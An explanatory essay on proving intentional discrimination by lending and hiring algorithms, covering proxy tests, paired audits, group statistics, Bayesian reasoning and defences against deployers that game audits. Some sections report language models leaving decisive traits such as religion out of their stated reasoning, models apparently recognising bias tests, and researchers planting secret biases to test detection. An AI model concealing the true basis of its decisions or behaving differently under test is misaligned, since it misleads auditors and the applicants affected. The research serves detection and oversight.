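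The table also contains the test for a proxy, which is whether the input still predicts the outcome once group membership is held fixed. For a pure proxy it does not, so for each group *g*:

P(repays | habit, *g*) = P(repays | no habit, *g*)

P is the proportion of people who repay among those who meet the conditions after the bar. Here the two sides are equal within each group, at 90% for group A and 80% for group B. The 5.5-point difference in repayment between people with and without the habit arises entirely because 86% of those with the habit belong to group B, compared with 31% of those without it.

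With many inputs, a statistician would run the same test by fitting a formula:

P(repays) = *a* + *b* × habit + *c* × group B

The variables for habit and group B each equal 1 for the people they describe and 0 for everyone else. If the statistician leaves out the group term, the habit coefficient *b* is minus 5.5 points. With the term included, *b* is zero and the group coefficient *c* is minus 10 points. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) describes a bank that predicts default from changes of surname and the number of joint accounts. Both lose all their predictive power once the bank's statistician adds marital status.

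Real inputs usually predict partly through their link with the group and partly on their own. Suppose that, within each group, people with the habit repaid 4 points less often, and the groups' overall rates stayed the same. The difference in the bottom row would grow to 8.4 points, and 4 of those points would remain after the test. Slightly more than half of the habit's predictive power would then come from its link with the group.

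The test also needs data that a tester may not have. Lenders see repayment only from people they accepted. US lenders generally aren't allowed to ask applicants their race, so the platform in the Coots audit estimated it from surnames and addresses. Errors in such estimates can cause some of the group's effect to be attributed to the habit, so a pure proxy can look partly legitimate. Even with perfect records on all 10,000 invented applicants, chance could produce an apparent within-group difference of nearly 2 points when there is no real difference.

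### Why the test cannot find a purpose

The calculation uses only the habit, the group and the repayment record, not who chose the habit or why. It therefore gives the same result whether the lender wanted to exclude group B or never checked.

Testing whether a variable is informative within both groups can also miss deliberate bias. A minimum income passes this test, but a lender could still set the minimum far above the level that repayment justifies because most of group B would fall short of it.

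The Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), which Prince and Schwarcz discuss. An employer had fired a worker whose pension was about to vest based on his years of service. Older workers tend to have served longer, but the Court held that service and age are distinct, and that firing someone over a pension is not in itself age discrimination. It would be if the employer had targeted people with that pension status because it assumed they were older. The test in the CFPB's new lending rule also depends on intention.

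### What adds evidence of purpose

The most obvious warning sign is a proxy variable with no apparent lawful explanation. Fagan asks how anyone could use "in innocence" a variable that is conspicuously tied to race and does little for a lawful goal. The question follows a remark by the Supreme Court in *Bray v. Alexandria Women's Health Clinic* (1993): "A tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews." A court can readily presume intent to disfavor a group when the targeted activity is one that almost only that group engages in and there is no sensible reason to target it. The Court did not presume intent in *Bray*, which concerned protesters at abortion clinics, because people may oppose abortion for reasons unrelated to hostility towards women.

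A missing explanation for a model's input is stronger evidence of purpose if a person chose the input than if software did. If software selected the shopping habit from several thousand candidates, nobody needed a theory of why it worked. An analyst who added it by hand presumably had a reason and should be able to give it. Because reasons are easy to invent afterwards ("people who shop like that are impulsive"), a note written before the model was built is much better evidence than an explanation that first appears in a lawyer's letter.

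A second kind of evidence is a large gap between groups in return for a small gain. Suppose the invented lender earns $100 on each loan that a customer repays and loses $400 on each default. The 3,500 applicants with the habit would then earn it $25,000, so refusing them all costs money. Profit doesn't explain the refusal, though caution or bad arithmetic might. If a default costs $500 instead, the same applicants would lose the lender $40,000, so refusing them makes commercial sense, although the entire saving comes from their membership of group B. This is "rational" proxy discrimination, and the figures are consistent with an honest lender as well as a prejudiced one.

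Fagan would require deployers to remove proxies whenever this doesn't reduce accuracy, and suggests that lawmakers could cap their use where removing them would reduce accuracy only slightly. This proposal concerns which models should be lawful, regardless of intent. It bears on intent when a deployer has retrained its model without the variable, seen almost no loss of accuracy, and put the variable back.

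How a variable entered the model can reveal more than its effect. Software typically tests a pool of candidate inputs and keeps the useful ones, and reviewers then check the result. If a manager asked for one input by name, or someone restored an input that the software had dropped, an investigator should find out why. Combinations of inputs written by hand deserve particular attention. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a boys' school that later admitted girls. Neither having attended the school nor being over a certain age identifies someone as a man, but a rule that requires both can pick out only men. Training software can also find such a combination, so the investigator needs the version history to see whether a person wrote it.

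Timing matters for similar reasons. After US lawmakers banned banks and insurers from considering race in the mid-twentieth century, many firms refused to serve mainly Black districts, a practice known as redlining, and said that race had nothing to do with it. Prince and Schwarcz cite insurance textbooks from the 1950s that stressed the importance of finding out applicants' race, and studies showing that redlining did not accurately reflect the risk in those districts. Together with the timing, this evidence suggests that firms deliberately used location as a proxy for race.

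Timing alone is weaker evidence of purpose when a model is involved, because a lender that deletes race and retrains may get new proxies the same day without anyone choosing them. A replacement is more suspicious if a person proposed it, or if it was added shortly after an internal report on how well it tracked race.

The sources disagree about how strongly knowledge of a bias suggests intent. Fagan imagines a university that routinely rejects applicants with an accent, which matches national origin 95% of the time, and argues that intent becomes more plausible if the university learns of the match and keeps rejecting them. Prince and Schwarcz go further and treat discrimination by a model as potentially intentional if someone knows about it and keeps using the model. US courts have not gone that far, since Feeney requires more than knowledge of the harm. A deployer with a credible independent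 reason can probably defend its use of a proxy even if the correlation is strong and there is proof that the deployer knew about it.

### The case against looking at inputs

Gillis argues that regulators should largely stop scrutinising inputs and test how models affect different groups of borrowers. Excluding a protected characteristic achieves little if the other data reveal it, and people are poor judges of which other inputs matter. Gillis and Spiess (2019) had already observed in *Big Data and Discrimination* that a lender can guarantee that software, unlike a loan officer, ignores an input, but that this does not ensure equal prices.

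The "input accountability test" of Bartlett and co-authors, which Gillis criticises, is stricter. It splits each input into a part that predicts repayment and a remainder. If the remainder correlates with a protected characteristic, the lender must drop the input. The shopping habit would fail, but Gillis thinks most ordinary credit data would fail too, and lenders might no longer be able to set individual prices at all. People with short credit histories could lose most, because unconventional data are sometimes the only evidence that they are reliable.

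Her objection is strongest against using a clean list of inputs as a defence. In 2019 the US housing department proposed letting a defendant answer a disparate impact claim by showing that its model used no close substitutes for protected characteristics. The department dropped the provision from its final rule in 2020. Under it, someone who wanted to mask discrimination could have deleted postcode, kept a less obvious combination of proxies, and used the list of inputs as a defence.

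Inputs can still help prove intent. Gillis asks which rules would produce fair lending, whereas a claimant in a disparate treatment case has to show what someone intended. Choosing an input is one of the few steps in building a model where a person's decision may leave a record, and a test of outcomes will not uncover that decision. A hand-picked input that closely matches a group and has no recorded justification should therefore count against the deployer, but the absence of obvious proxies should count for little in its favour. Fagan would have claimants find the better model, provided that they can get data for testing. Claimants against the invented lender would need the repayment figures for each group, which the lender holds.

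## How much can a system's outputs alone say about intent?

Lenders rarely share repayment figures, but outsiders can often see their decisions. A rejected applicant, a regulator or a researcher may have black-box access to a model, meaning they can only send it inputs and see its outputs. They can submit pairs of applications that differ in one trait, or collect many decisions and compare groups. Both methods are decades older than AI, and US courts have long experience judging what each can prove.

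### Paired tests

In a paired test, an investigator copies an application, changes one trait and submits both versions. If the decisions differ consistently across repeated tests, the trait caused the difference. CVs seldom state race, so economists who test employers usually change the name to a distinctively Black or White one.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 language models on hiring decisions. They wrote 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for real US job advertisements, changed only the name within each pair, and had each model decide whether each candidate should get a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of pairs. In the other 1,396 pairs, it chose the White name 953 times and the Black name 443 times. If neither group had an advantage, each would be chosen about 698 times, and chance would typically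 move that count by about 19 (one standard deviation). The actual counts are 255 away from 698, more than 13 standard deviations, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Across all pairs, the gap was 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suspect that training meant to make models behave acceptably first reversed the old bias and later moved models towards neutrality. An employer that bought one of these models could have ended up with a racial preference in either direction without choosing it.

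In court, this is strong evidence of but-for cause and weak evidence of purpose. In some cases the tester can bring the claim. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court let a tester sue because a landlord had falsely told her that no flats were available, although she never meant to rent one. Kim and Eisler want courts to extend that right to people who test algorithms with made-up applicants. They add that, in 2020, a federal court found that using fictitious profiles for an audit did not break the main US law against computer misuse.

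Outputs point more directly to a person's decision when they show a pattern that training seldom produces. Suppose a lender's system refuses everyone aged 60 or over but approves otherwise identical applicants who are a day short of 60. A trained model can learn that risk rises with age, but a sharp cutoff at a round number, whatever the applicant's income or record, suggests that somebody wrote a rule.

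A paired test that finds no difference is harder to interpret. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five recent language models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, and found no demographic difference that remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. To check their method, they planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings. The method measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but it measured one of 0.10 as 0.08, with a margin of error that included zero. It could therefore have missed small biases.

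They also found that coming first on the list moved a candidate up by 0.11 of a place, about twice the largest demographic effect on the same measure, though the margins of error were too wide to establish that position mattered more. When they submitted four copies of one application under four names, the models ranked them equal every time. The models described a fairness or bias test 89% of the time when asked an open question about the purpose of such a request. But they also ranked copies equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties may have occurred because the applications were otherwise identical or because the models recognized a test.

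Paired tests also miss masked bias unless the investigator already suspects the proxy. Someone testing the invented lender would have to think of changing the shopping habit.

### Comparing groups

Group statistics don't require the investigator to guess the mechanism. The leading US case is about juries. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court considered grand juries in Hidalgo County, Texas, where 79.1% of the population was Mexican American. Over 11 years the county summoned 870 people, of whom 339 were Mexican American. The Court compared this with random selection:

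expected number = 870 × 0.791 ≈ 688

standard deviation = √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) ≈ 12

The shortfall of 349 is about 29 standard deviations. The Court noted that a social scientist would doubt that selection was random if the difference exceeded "two or three standard deviations". Chance alone produces a difference of at least two standard deviations in about 5% of cases and at least three in about 0.3%.

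The Court relied on more than the statistics when it upheld a finding of intentional discrimination. Commissioners had chosen the names themselves under a system open to abuse, and Texas did not call them to explain how they had done it.

In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the U.S. government accused a school district near St Louis of deliberately hiring few Black teachers. The Supreme Court accepted that "gross statistical disparities" may be enough on their own to establish an initial case of deliberate discrimination, which the employer must then answer. The trial judge had compared the share of Black teachers with the share of Black pupils. The justices rejected this because the right comparison was with qualified teachers in the local labour market.

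The result also depended on which area counted as the district's labor market. The district had hired 405 teachers in two years, of whom 15, or 3.7%, were Black. In the county and the city of St Louis together, 15.4% of teachers were Black, so the expected number was 62 and the shortfall was more than six standard deviations. In the county alone, the share was 5.7%, the expected number was 23, and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. The city had a policy of trying to keep its teaching staff half Black, so the district could reasonably object to including it. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide which area to use. A lender and its accusers could similarly disagree over whether to compare all applicants or only those with similar incomes.

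The number of standard deviations also depends on sample size. In *Boykins v. Maggio* (OpenJurist), a Louisiana case, a federal appeals court expected 27 Black jurors out of 192 and found 17, a shortfall of more than a third but only two standard deviations. If a large lender decides 200,000 applications, half from each of two groups, and approves 50% of one group and 49% of the other, the difference is tiny but amounts to about 4.5 standard deviations.

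Regulators therefore also look at the size of the disparity. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission treats a group's selection rate as substantially lower if it is under four-fifths of another group's rate. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, stress that the agency itself calls this "merely a rule of thumb" and that computer scientists often mistake it for the law. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) applies both criteria, a ratio below 0.8 and statistical significance, to real hiring algorithms. Across all positions, no racial group's ratio fell below 0.8, but the study argues that analysts should examine each position separately when one vendor screens for many. Pooled figures could hide a biased rule that one employer had added.

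Kim and Eisler point out that group statistics are more useful when a single model is involved, because it applies one process to everybody, which makes it easier to attribute a gap between groups to the system. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let 1.5 million women sue together because thousands of managers had made the disputed decisions in their own ways. In Derek Mobley's case against Workday, however, the judge has described Workday's recommendation system as a "unified policy".

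Showing that a gap in a system's outputs is too large to be chance does not make it easier to attribute the gap to intent. The reasoning in Castaneda rules out chance, and when people choose names by hand, a selection that chance cannot explain suggests that they paid attention to ethnicity. But a model that has learned a proxy for ethnicity from old records can also differ from random selection by many standard deviations, although nobody intended it. Its deployer will blame the data, and a calculation based on random selection cannot test that explanation.

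### Is the gap typical of an honest model?

A better comparison is with other models the deployer could have built from the same data. Training involves random choices, such as which records the software learns from and in what order, so each run produces a different model, often with almost the same accuracy. Researchers call this model multiplicity.

The differences can be large for particular groups. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, trained about four million models on public datasets about income, employment and mortgages. For each combination of dataset and method, they drew 45 samples of 3,000 people and trained 5,000 models on each sample. The models' widest and narrowest gaps in selection rates between white and non-white people were often about 20% apart, while their accuracy usually varied by less than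 5%. The researchers expect less variation from models trained on the much larger datasets that lenders use.

An auditor can compare a deployed model against this variation. Suppose the invented lender from the previous section has data on applicants' incomes and payment histories as well as the shopping habit. Its deployed model refuses everyone with the habit, so it approves 90% of group A and 40% of group B, a ratio of 0.44. The auditor gets the lender's data, trains 200 models only to predict repayment, and has each one approve 65% of all applicants, as the deployed model does. All 200 are about as accurate as the deployed model, and their approval ratios range from 0.72 to 0.90.

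| Model | Group A approved | Group B approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained, narrowest gap | 68.4% | 61.6% | 0.90 |
| Retrained, widest gap | 75.6% | 54.4% | 0.72 |
| Deployed | 90% | 40% | 0.44 |

If the deployed model had come from the same process as the other 200, it would have had a 1 in 201 chance, or about 0.5%, of having the lowest ratio. The size of the gap matters too, because the deployed model's ratio is 0.28 below the next lowest, while the other 200 span only 0.18.

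The auditor can conclude that the lender did something different from the auditor, which rules out the excuse that any model trained on these data would have had the same gap. But the difference may be innocent. The lender may have trained on older records, or predicted a single late payment instead of default. An engineer may have joined two tables wrongly. The model may include a score bought from another firm, or a rule that staff added after a wave of fraud. An investigator can check each of these explanations against the lender's files. If the lender offers one, the auditor can also repeat the 200 runs with that change and see whether the ratio falls to about 0.44.

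A typical gap doesn't clear the lender either. If someone tampered with the training data, the auditor's models will inherit the bias and the deployed model's gap will look normal. If the ratio had been 0.72, the lender might have got that model by chance or picked it for its gap. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that a model chosen at random from equally accurate ones can be significantly more discriminatory than the least discriminatory of them. A lender could therefore end up with a discriminatory model without intending to.

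Two models can make the same decisions for different reasons. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a 2020 study of two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions for every person in the data. Gender influenced one model's decisions, while the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. Past outcomes alone could not tell the models apart. Tests on pairs of invented applicants who differ only in gender might, because they can include combinations of traits that the data may not contain.

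### When the deployer has seen a better model

The auditor's 200 models also matter to a different claim, disparate impact. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) sets out who has to prove what when such a claim is about jobs. Once the claimant has shown the harm and the employer has shown an important business goal, the claimant can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative existed, meaning another model or rule that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) describes such an alternative as evidence of "an avoidable disparate impact".

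*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that equally accurate models are so common that someone who makes some effort can almost certainly find one with a smaller gap than the original. This helps disparate impact claimants, although Chien and colleagues, who studied 15 US enforcement actions, list finding such a model among the practical problems that investigators still need researchers to solve. The existence of such a model does very little to show intent, because if one exists for nearly every deployer, investigators can't use it to tell a prejudiced lender from a careless one.

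What matters for intent is whether the deployer knew about the better model, and why it said no. The cost of looking is one possible reason, since a search could go on forever. Hays and colleagues propose a rule for stopping. Before each new training run, the developer calculates an upper limit on how much that run can be expected to narrow the gap, and stops when this is worth less than the run costs. The limit is the product of two numbers: the most the gap could shrink, which is the whole of the best gap so far, and the highest plausible chance that the next model will beat the best one. With 95% confidence, after *t* models, that chance is at most:

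1 − ((*t* − 1)/0.05 + 1)^(−1/(*t* − 1))

For the invented lender, *t* is 200 and the formula gives about 4.1%. The best model has a gap of 6.8 percentage points, so one more run would narrow it by at most 0.28 points on average. In the experiments, after about 60 models each further run gained only hundredths of a percent. Those runs cost about $0.00004 each. Bigger models cost far more, and a lender must also validate whatever it deploys, but the price of retraining alone will often be a poor excuse.

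The law sets no threshold for how much added cost is too much. Hays and colleagues note that the US housing department wrote in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", and in 2023 that some added cost would not by itself rule out a less discriminatory alternative.

Another possible reason for refusing is legal advice that choosing a model for its smaller racial gap could itself be intentional discrimination. A memo giving that advice, written at the time, would be good evidence against an accusation of hostility.

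Refusing an equally accurate model with a smaller gap once is weak evidence of purpose, and repeated refusals are stronger evidence. Suppose the lender trains 200 equally accurate models each year, and for three years running its managers choose one of the 20 with the widest gaps. If they chose without regard to the gap, the chance of this would be one in ten each year, or one in 1,000 over the three years. The managers might still have been choosing for something that goes along with a wide gap, such as profit, and an investigator could test that by ranking the same 600 models by profit. The investigator would need the lender's log of every model it trained, because the outputs of the three deployed models would not show which models the managers passed over. With that log, the investigator could also reverse the calculation by Hays and colleagues, using the point where a firm stopped searching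 to work out how much it valued a smaller gap.

### From a pattern to a probability

The 0.5% figure for the lender's outlier is easy to misread as a 0.5% chance that the lender is honest. It is the chance that one particular honest process would give so low a ratio. To find out how likely deliberate bias is, an investigator needs two more numbers: how often the pattern would appear for all innocent reasons, including wrong tables and odd targets, and how common deliberate bias was to begin with. Bayes' rule combines them:

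odds after the evidence = odds before × P(pattern | deliberate) / P(pattern | not deliberate)

Suppose that half of the lenders that discriminate on purpose would show such a pattern, and that 5% of the others would. The pattern is then ten times as likely under deliberate bias. If 1% of lenders discriminate on purpose, then among 1,000 lenders, 5 of the 10 deliberate ones show the pattern, but so do about 50 of the 990 others. A lender that shows the pattern therefore has about a 9% probability of discriminating on purpose. If 20% discriminate on purpose, 100 of the 200 deliberate ones show the pattern, as do 40 of the 800 others, and the probability is about 71%.

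Claimants in US civil cases generally have to show that their account is more likely than not. If the evidence is ten times more likely under deliberate bias than under accidental bias, they meet that standard only if the probability of deliberate bias was above about 9% before considering that evidence. Nobody has measured how common masking is, so any starting figure for lenders in general is a guess. Facts about a particular lender can raise the figure, such as an earlier settlement over the same districts or a manager who explicitly asked for the behavior.

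Each further finding multiplies the odds again. If a second finding is five times likelier under deliberate bias, the 9% becomes about 34%. This works only if, whether or not the bias was deliberate, one finding doesn't change how likely the other is. Two findings that one engineering mistake could have caused should not count twice. The ratio of ten is a guess as well, but writing the numbers down makes each side state how often it thinks honest firms produce such a pattern.

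### Influences that a language model does not mention

A language model's output often includes written reasoning, which could in principle reveal why the model refused someone. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated way to find influences that the reasoning leaves out, using only black-box access.

Another language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes traits that might sway a decision. For each trait, it writes two versions of many applications, one with more of the trait and one with less, and a check then discards pairs that also differ in other ways. The model under test makes a decision on each version. As in the study by Gao and colleagues, only pairs with different decisions count. The method reports a trait if it meets two conditions. The decisions in those pairs must favor the version with more of the trait, or the version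 with less, more often than chance would explain, after correcting for the number of traits tested. The tested model must also leave the trait out of its stated reasons in at least 70% of those pairs.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 received two loan applications with the same finances that differed in a sentence about religion. It refused one because of the applicant's debt-to-income ratio and approved the other despite the same ratio. Overall, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In the main results, every unmentioned gender effect favoured women, and every unmentioned racial or ethnic effect favoured minorities. The tests also found unmentioned preferences for fluent English and formal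 writing in loan decisions.

They then deliberately biased one model, Gemma 3 27B, by instructing it to favour or disfavour applicants with a certain trait, using 20 traits in both directions. In 40 cases the instructions told it to keep the preference out of its reasoning, and in another 40 to state it. The method caught 34 of the 40 secret biases (85%), got the direction right each time, and correctly flagged none of the 40 stated ones. In the six cases it missed, the effect on decisions was statistically significant, but the software that checks the reasoning wrongly concluded that the model had cited the trait. An auditor who cared only about the effect would have had the evidence in those cases too.

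The 85% figure is probably optimistic for a real investigation. The researchers chose the 20 traits from those their method had already proposed, so the test did not show whether it would propose an unexpected one, such as a shopping habit. The planted preferences were also absolute rules, which are easier to detect than slight preferences. Five repeated runs on one model and task all found a gender effect, but only two found an ethnicity effect.

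The method doesn't separate planted biases from accidental ones. The seven models left traits out of their reasoning without being told to, so an omission doesn't show that somebody ordered it. For a deployed system, the auditor can run the same tests on the underlying commercial model without the deployer's instructions, which gives a comparison like the one with retrained models. The models that Gao and colleagues tested had racial gaps of about three points at most. If a hiring tool built on one of them had a gap of 30 points, the likely source would be something the deployer added, and the auditor would know to ask for the instructions. However, a dishonest deployer may give auditors different answers from everyone else, which would make the comparison unreliable.

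## How can an audit stay reliable when the deployer is determined to pass it?

A deployer can defeat all the tests in the previous section by giving an auditor different answers from those that ordinary users get, which is called audit manipulation. It can also generate explanations afterwards that make its decisions look fair. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) notes that regulators currently have to announce an audit in advance, which gives a deployer time to prepare. An auditor can respond by checking the answers against other evidence, hiding which questions matter, or making the deployer commit to one model.

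### Questions with known answers

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest that the auditor collect cases whose right answers it knows. If the system moderates social media posts, these could be posts that clearly break no rule. The auditor submits the cases, measures the gap between groups and counts the wrong answers. A deployer that changes answers to narrow the gap will usually make some of them wrong. If there are more mistakes than a competent model would make, the auditor can conclude that the answers did not come from the model customers deal with.

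The auditor has to keep the test cases private. The researchers prove that a deployer that knows them can always give answers that look fair and contain few enough mistakes to pass, unless no competent model could treat the groups equally on that task. In that case, the auditor would know the result without querying the system. Public benchmark datasets therefore don't work for this purpose, however large they are.

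A deployer can hide some bias even when the audit cases are private. The researchers simulated audits with US census data, used to predict whether someone had a job, and with photographs of celebrities. Deployers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. When the task was to recognise a smile, the gap they could hide shrank towards zero as the auditor asked more questions. For the other tasks, they could still hide some of the gap even with 5,000 questions. Honest models vary more in accuracy on hard tasks, so the auditor has to tolerate more mistakes, and a dishonest deployer can use that tolerance to hide bias.

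The method also works only if the groups' true outcomes differ. In the invented lender's records, 90% of group A and 80% of group B repaid. If both groups had repaid equally often, a lender that refused too many people from group B could even out its answers across the groups and make them more accurate, so the auditor would find fewer mistakes. The method is also hard to apply to lending because nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid. It suits decisions that someone can check independently, such as whether a claimant meets the written conditions for a benefit.

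### Comparing the audit channel with real decisions

An auditor that doesn't know the right answers may still be able to check whether the deployer gives it the same answers as its customers. Under EU rules, large platforms often give auditors a dedicated connection for their test questions. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, since revised) proves that an auditor relying on this connection alone cannot detect manipulation that brings the gap between groups within the legal limit, however many questions it asks. The paper proposes a two-source audit, which compares answers from the dedicated connection with those from a source the deployer cannot tailor to the auditor, such as its public website.

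The two sources rarely match perfectly, even if the deployer is honest. A customer may misreport a detail, or the website may collect less information than the audit form. The auditor therefore estimates how many innocent mismatches to expect and checks whether the actual number is too high for them to explain.

Suppose a regulator auditing the invented lender collects decision letters from 100 past applicants, 50 from each group, and enters the same details in the lender's audit channel. From independent sources, it estimates that 5% of the pairs would disagree even if the lender were honest. If the lender has altered a share *g* of its audit answers, the chance that a given pair disagrees is:

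P(mismatch) = *g* × 0.95 + (1 − *g*) × 0.05

An honest lender would produce five mismatches on average and ten or more only about 3% of the time, so the regulator sets its alarm threshold at ten. The audited lender's deployed model approves 90% of group A and 40% of group B. To satisfy the four-fifths rule, the lender has to show approval for at least 72% of group B in its audit channel, so it must alter the answers for 32% of the group, or 16% of all pairs. A lender with a real approval ratio of 0.72, the widest gap among the 200 retrained models, would have to alter only 3%.

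| | Honest lender | Hides a ratio of 0.72 | Hides a ratio of 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers altered | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Expected mismatches in 100 pairs | 5 | 7.7 | 19.4 |
| Chance of an alarm with 100 pairs | 3% | 24% | over 99% |
| Chance of an alarm with 1,000 pairs | 4% | 96% | over 99% |

In the last row, the alarm is raised at 63 mismatches. A lender has to lie a lot to hide a large bias, and 100 letters are enough to expose it. A lender whose bias is just over the limit will probably escape detection unless the regulator can collect many more letters.

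Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the method on the 1994 US census data that Weerts and colleagues also used. Their biased model gave women a favourable prediction only 24% as often as men, yet it could appear compliant to an auditor who used only the audit channel. To match the two sources, the auditor guessed people's sex from the last letters of their first names, which was right 94.2% of the time. With a budget of 750 questions, the auditor caught the manipulation 70% of the time using 127 cross-checks, and every time using about 340. Cross-checks use up questions that the auditor needs to measure the gap. With about 340 cross-checks, the margin of error on the fairness ratio was 57%, so the auditor would have proved the deception but learned little about the size of the bias.

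The test fails if the deployer can recognise the auditor in the second source or influence the estimate of innocent mismatches. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues compare preventing such influence to ensuring the independence of financial auditors. They recommend separate verdicts for unfairness and manipulation because the two call for different legal responses.

### Hiding which questions count

In an audit of 400 questions, half about each group, changing two answers can shift the gap between the groups by one percentage point, and an auditor is unlikely to find the changes. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) make such changes harder by hiding from the deployer which questions count. The auditor and the deployer first agree on a long list of cases. The deployer runs its model on all of them, stores the answers in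 a table and sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the table, so that any later change would show.

The auditor then picks cases at random and fetches their answers using private information retrieval. The auditor sends an encrypted request, the deployer's computer combines it with the whole table, and the auditor decrypts the reply. The deployer cannot tell which answers the auditor fetched, and the auditor learns no other answers. Each lookup took about 0.03 seconds with a 128 MiB table and 3.6 seconds with an 8 GiB one.

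Because any case might count, a deployer that wants to hide a gap has to change answers throughout the list. It also has to change more than the bare minimum, in case the auditor happens to draw an unfavourable sample. The auditor mixes in some cases for which it already knows what customers get, and one wrong answer among them exposes the manipulation. If the deployer has changed *m* of *n* answers, and the auditor includes *k* known cases, the chance of detection is:

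P(detection) = 1 − (1 − *q* × *m*/*n*)^*k*

The researchers set *q*, the chance that the deployer fails to recognise a known case, at 0.8. They calculated the chance that an auditor with 50 known cases catches a deployer that hides half of its gap. COMPAS is a US tool that predicts reoffending, and the last row concerns software that detects hate speech.

| Data and groups | Changes needed, ordinary audit | Changes needed, hidden questions | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden questions |
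|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card default, gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The method works best when the gap is wide and both groups are well represented. In the hate speech data, the smaller group made up only 8% of the cases and the gap was 0.8 percentage points, so there was little bias to hide or detect. The credit card result is more worrying for auditors of lenders, because a deployer would still escape detection almost two-thirds of the time.

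Both sides know the full list, so a deployer willing to alter its answers to all of it can still pass. The list must also resemble the deployer's real customers, or a clean result will reveal little about how the deployer treats them. The auditor still needs known cases from outside, so hiding the questions strengthens the other two checks but cannot replace them.

An auditor may also be dishonest, for example when several organisations pool their results and one of them is working for the deployer. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) simulates a group of 22 auditors in which two dishonest members could make a clearly unfair language model look fair. The paper proposes a defence in which honest auditors give less weight to any member whose figures don't fit its own earlier reports. With this defence, no model with a large or moderate bias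 passed, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, but models close to the fairness limit remained hard to judge.

### Committing to one model

A deployer can also answer an audit honestly and change its model the next day. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much a one-off audit leaves open if the deployer only has to stand by the answers it gave. In the worst case, the gap can grow by at least:

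(*N* − *B*) / *s*

*N* is the number of people whose decisions the deployer could reverse to widen the gap, *B* is the number of cases the auditor checked, and *s* is the size of the larger group. Suppose the invented lender passes an audit with the fairest of the 200 retrained models, which refuses 1,580 of the 5,000 people in group A and approves 3,080 of the 5,000 in group B, so *N* is 4,660. After an audit of 1,000 cases, the gap could grow by 73 percentage points, from 7 to 80, without contradicting any audited answer. Verma and colleagues found smaller changes with ordinary models, which are less flexible than the formula assumes, but a larger audit reduced the problem without ever eliminating it.

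Cryptography offers a way to close this loophole. The deployer first publishes a commitment, which is a short code computed from its model. Nobody can work out the model from the code, and the deployer cannot later present a different model that matches it. The deployer can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a calculation with the committed model gave a certain result, without revealing the model.

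*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that uses a secret model to approve or deny claims. The insurer commits to the model and proves to an auditor that the model meets the required standard. Later it gives each customer a proof that the same model decided their claim. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for a bank's credit scores.

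An audit is more reliable if the deployer has to commit to its model before the auditor draws the test cases. Luck and colleagues found that six of nine published schemes were at least partly vulnerable to a deployer that knew the audit data before it committed to its model. In their safer version, the deployer commits, the auditor draws fresh cases, and the deployer then proves its result. In an accuracy audit, 10,000 cases guarantee that a model that passes has a true error rate at most four percentage points above the permitted level, with a 0.1% risk of being wrong. With 40,000 cases, the margin falls to two points. An auditor that reuses its cases loses this guarantee because, as with public datasets, the deployer may know the cases before it commits.

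Proving every decision can be slow. One earlier system took about four minutes per customer for a tiny network with 130 parameters (adjustable numbers). *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) postpones the slow part. Each customer sends the auditor a sealed record of their application and the decision, which adds about 0.23 seconds. Later, the deployer proves that the gap across all the records is within the limit, and that the committed model produced the decisions in a random sample of them. For a model with 42.5 million parameters, this takes just under ten seconds per customer on average. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is faster still, with one 343-second proof for a model with 47 million parameters. But it calculates an upper bound on the gap from the model's parameters and population statistics, and does not examine any customer's decision.

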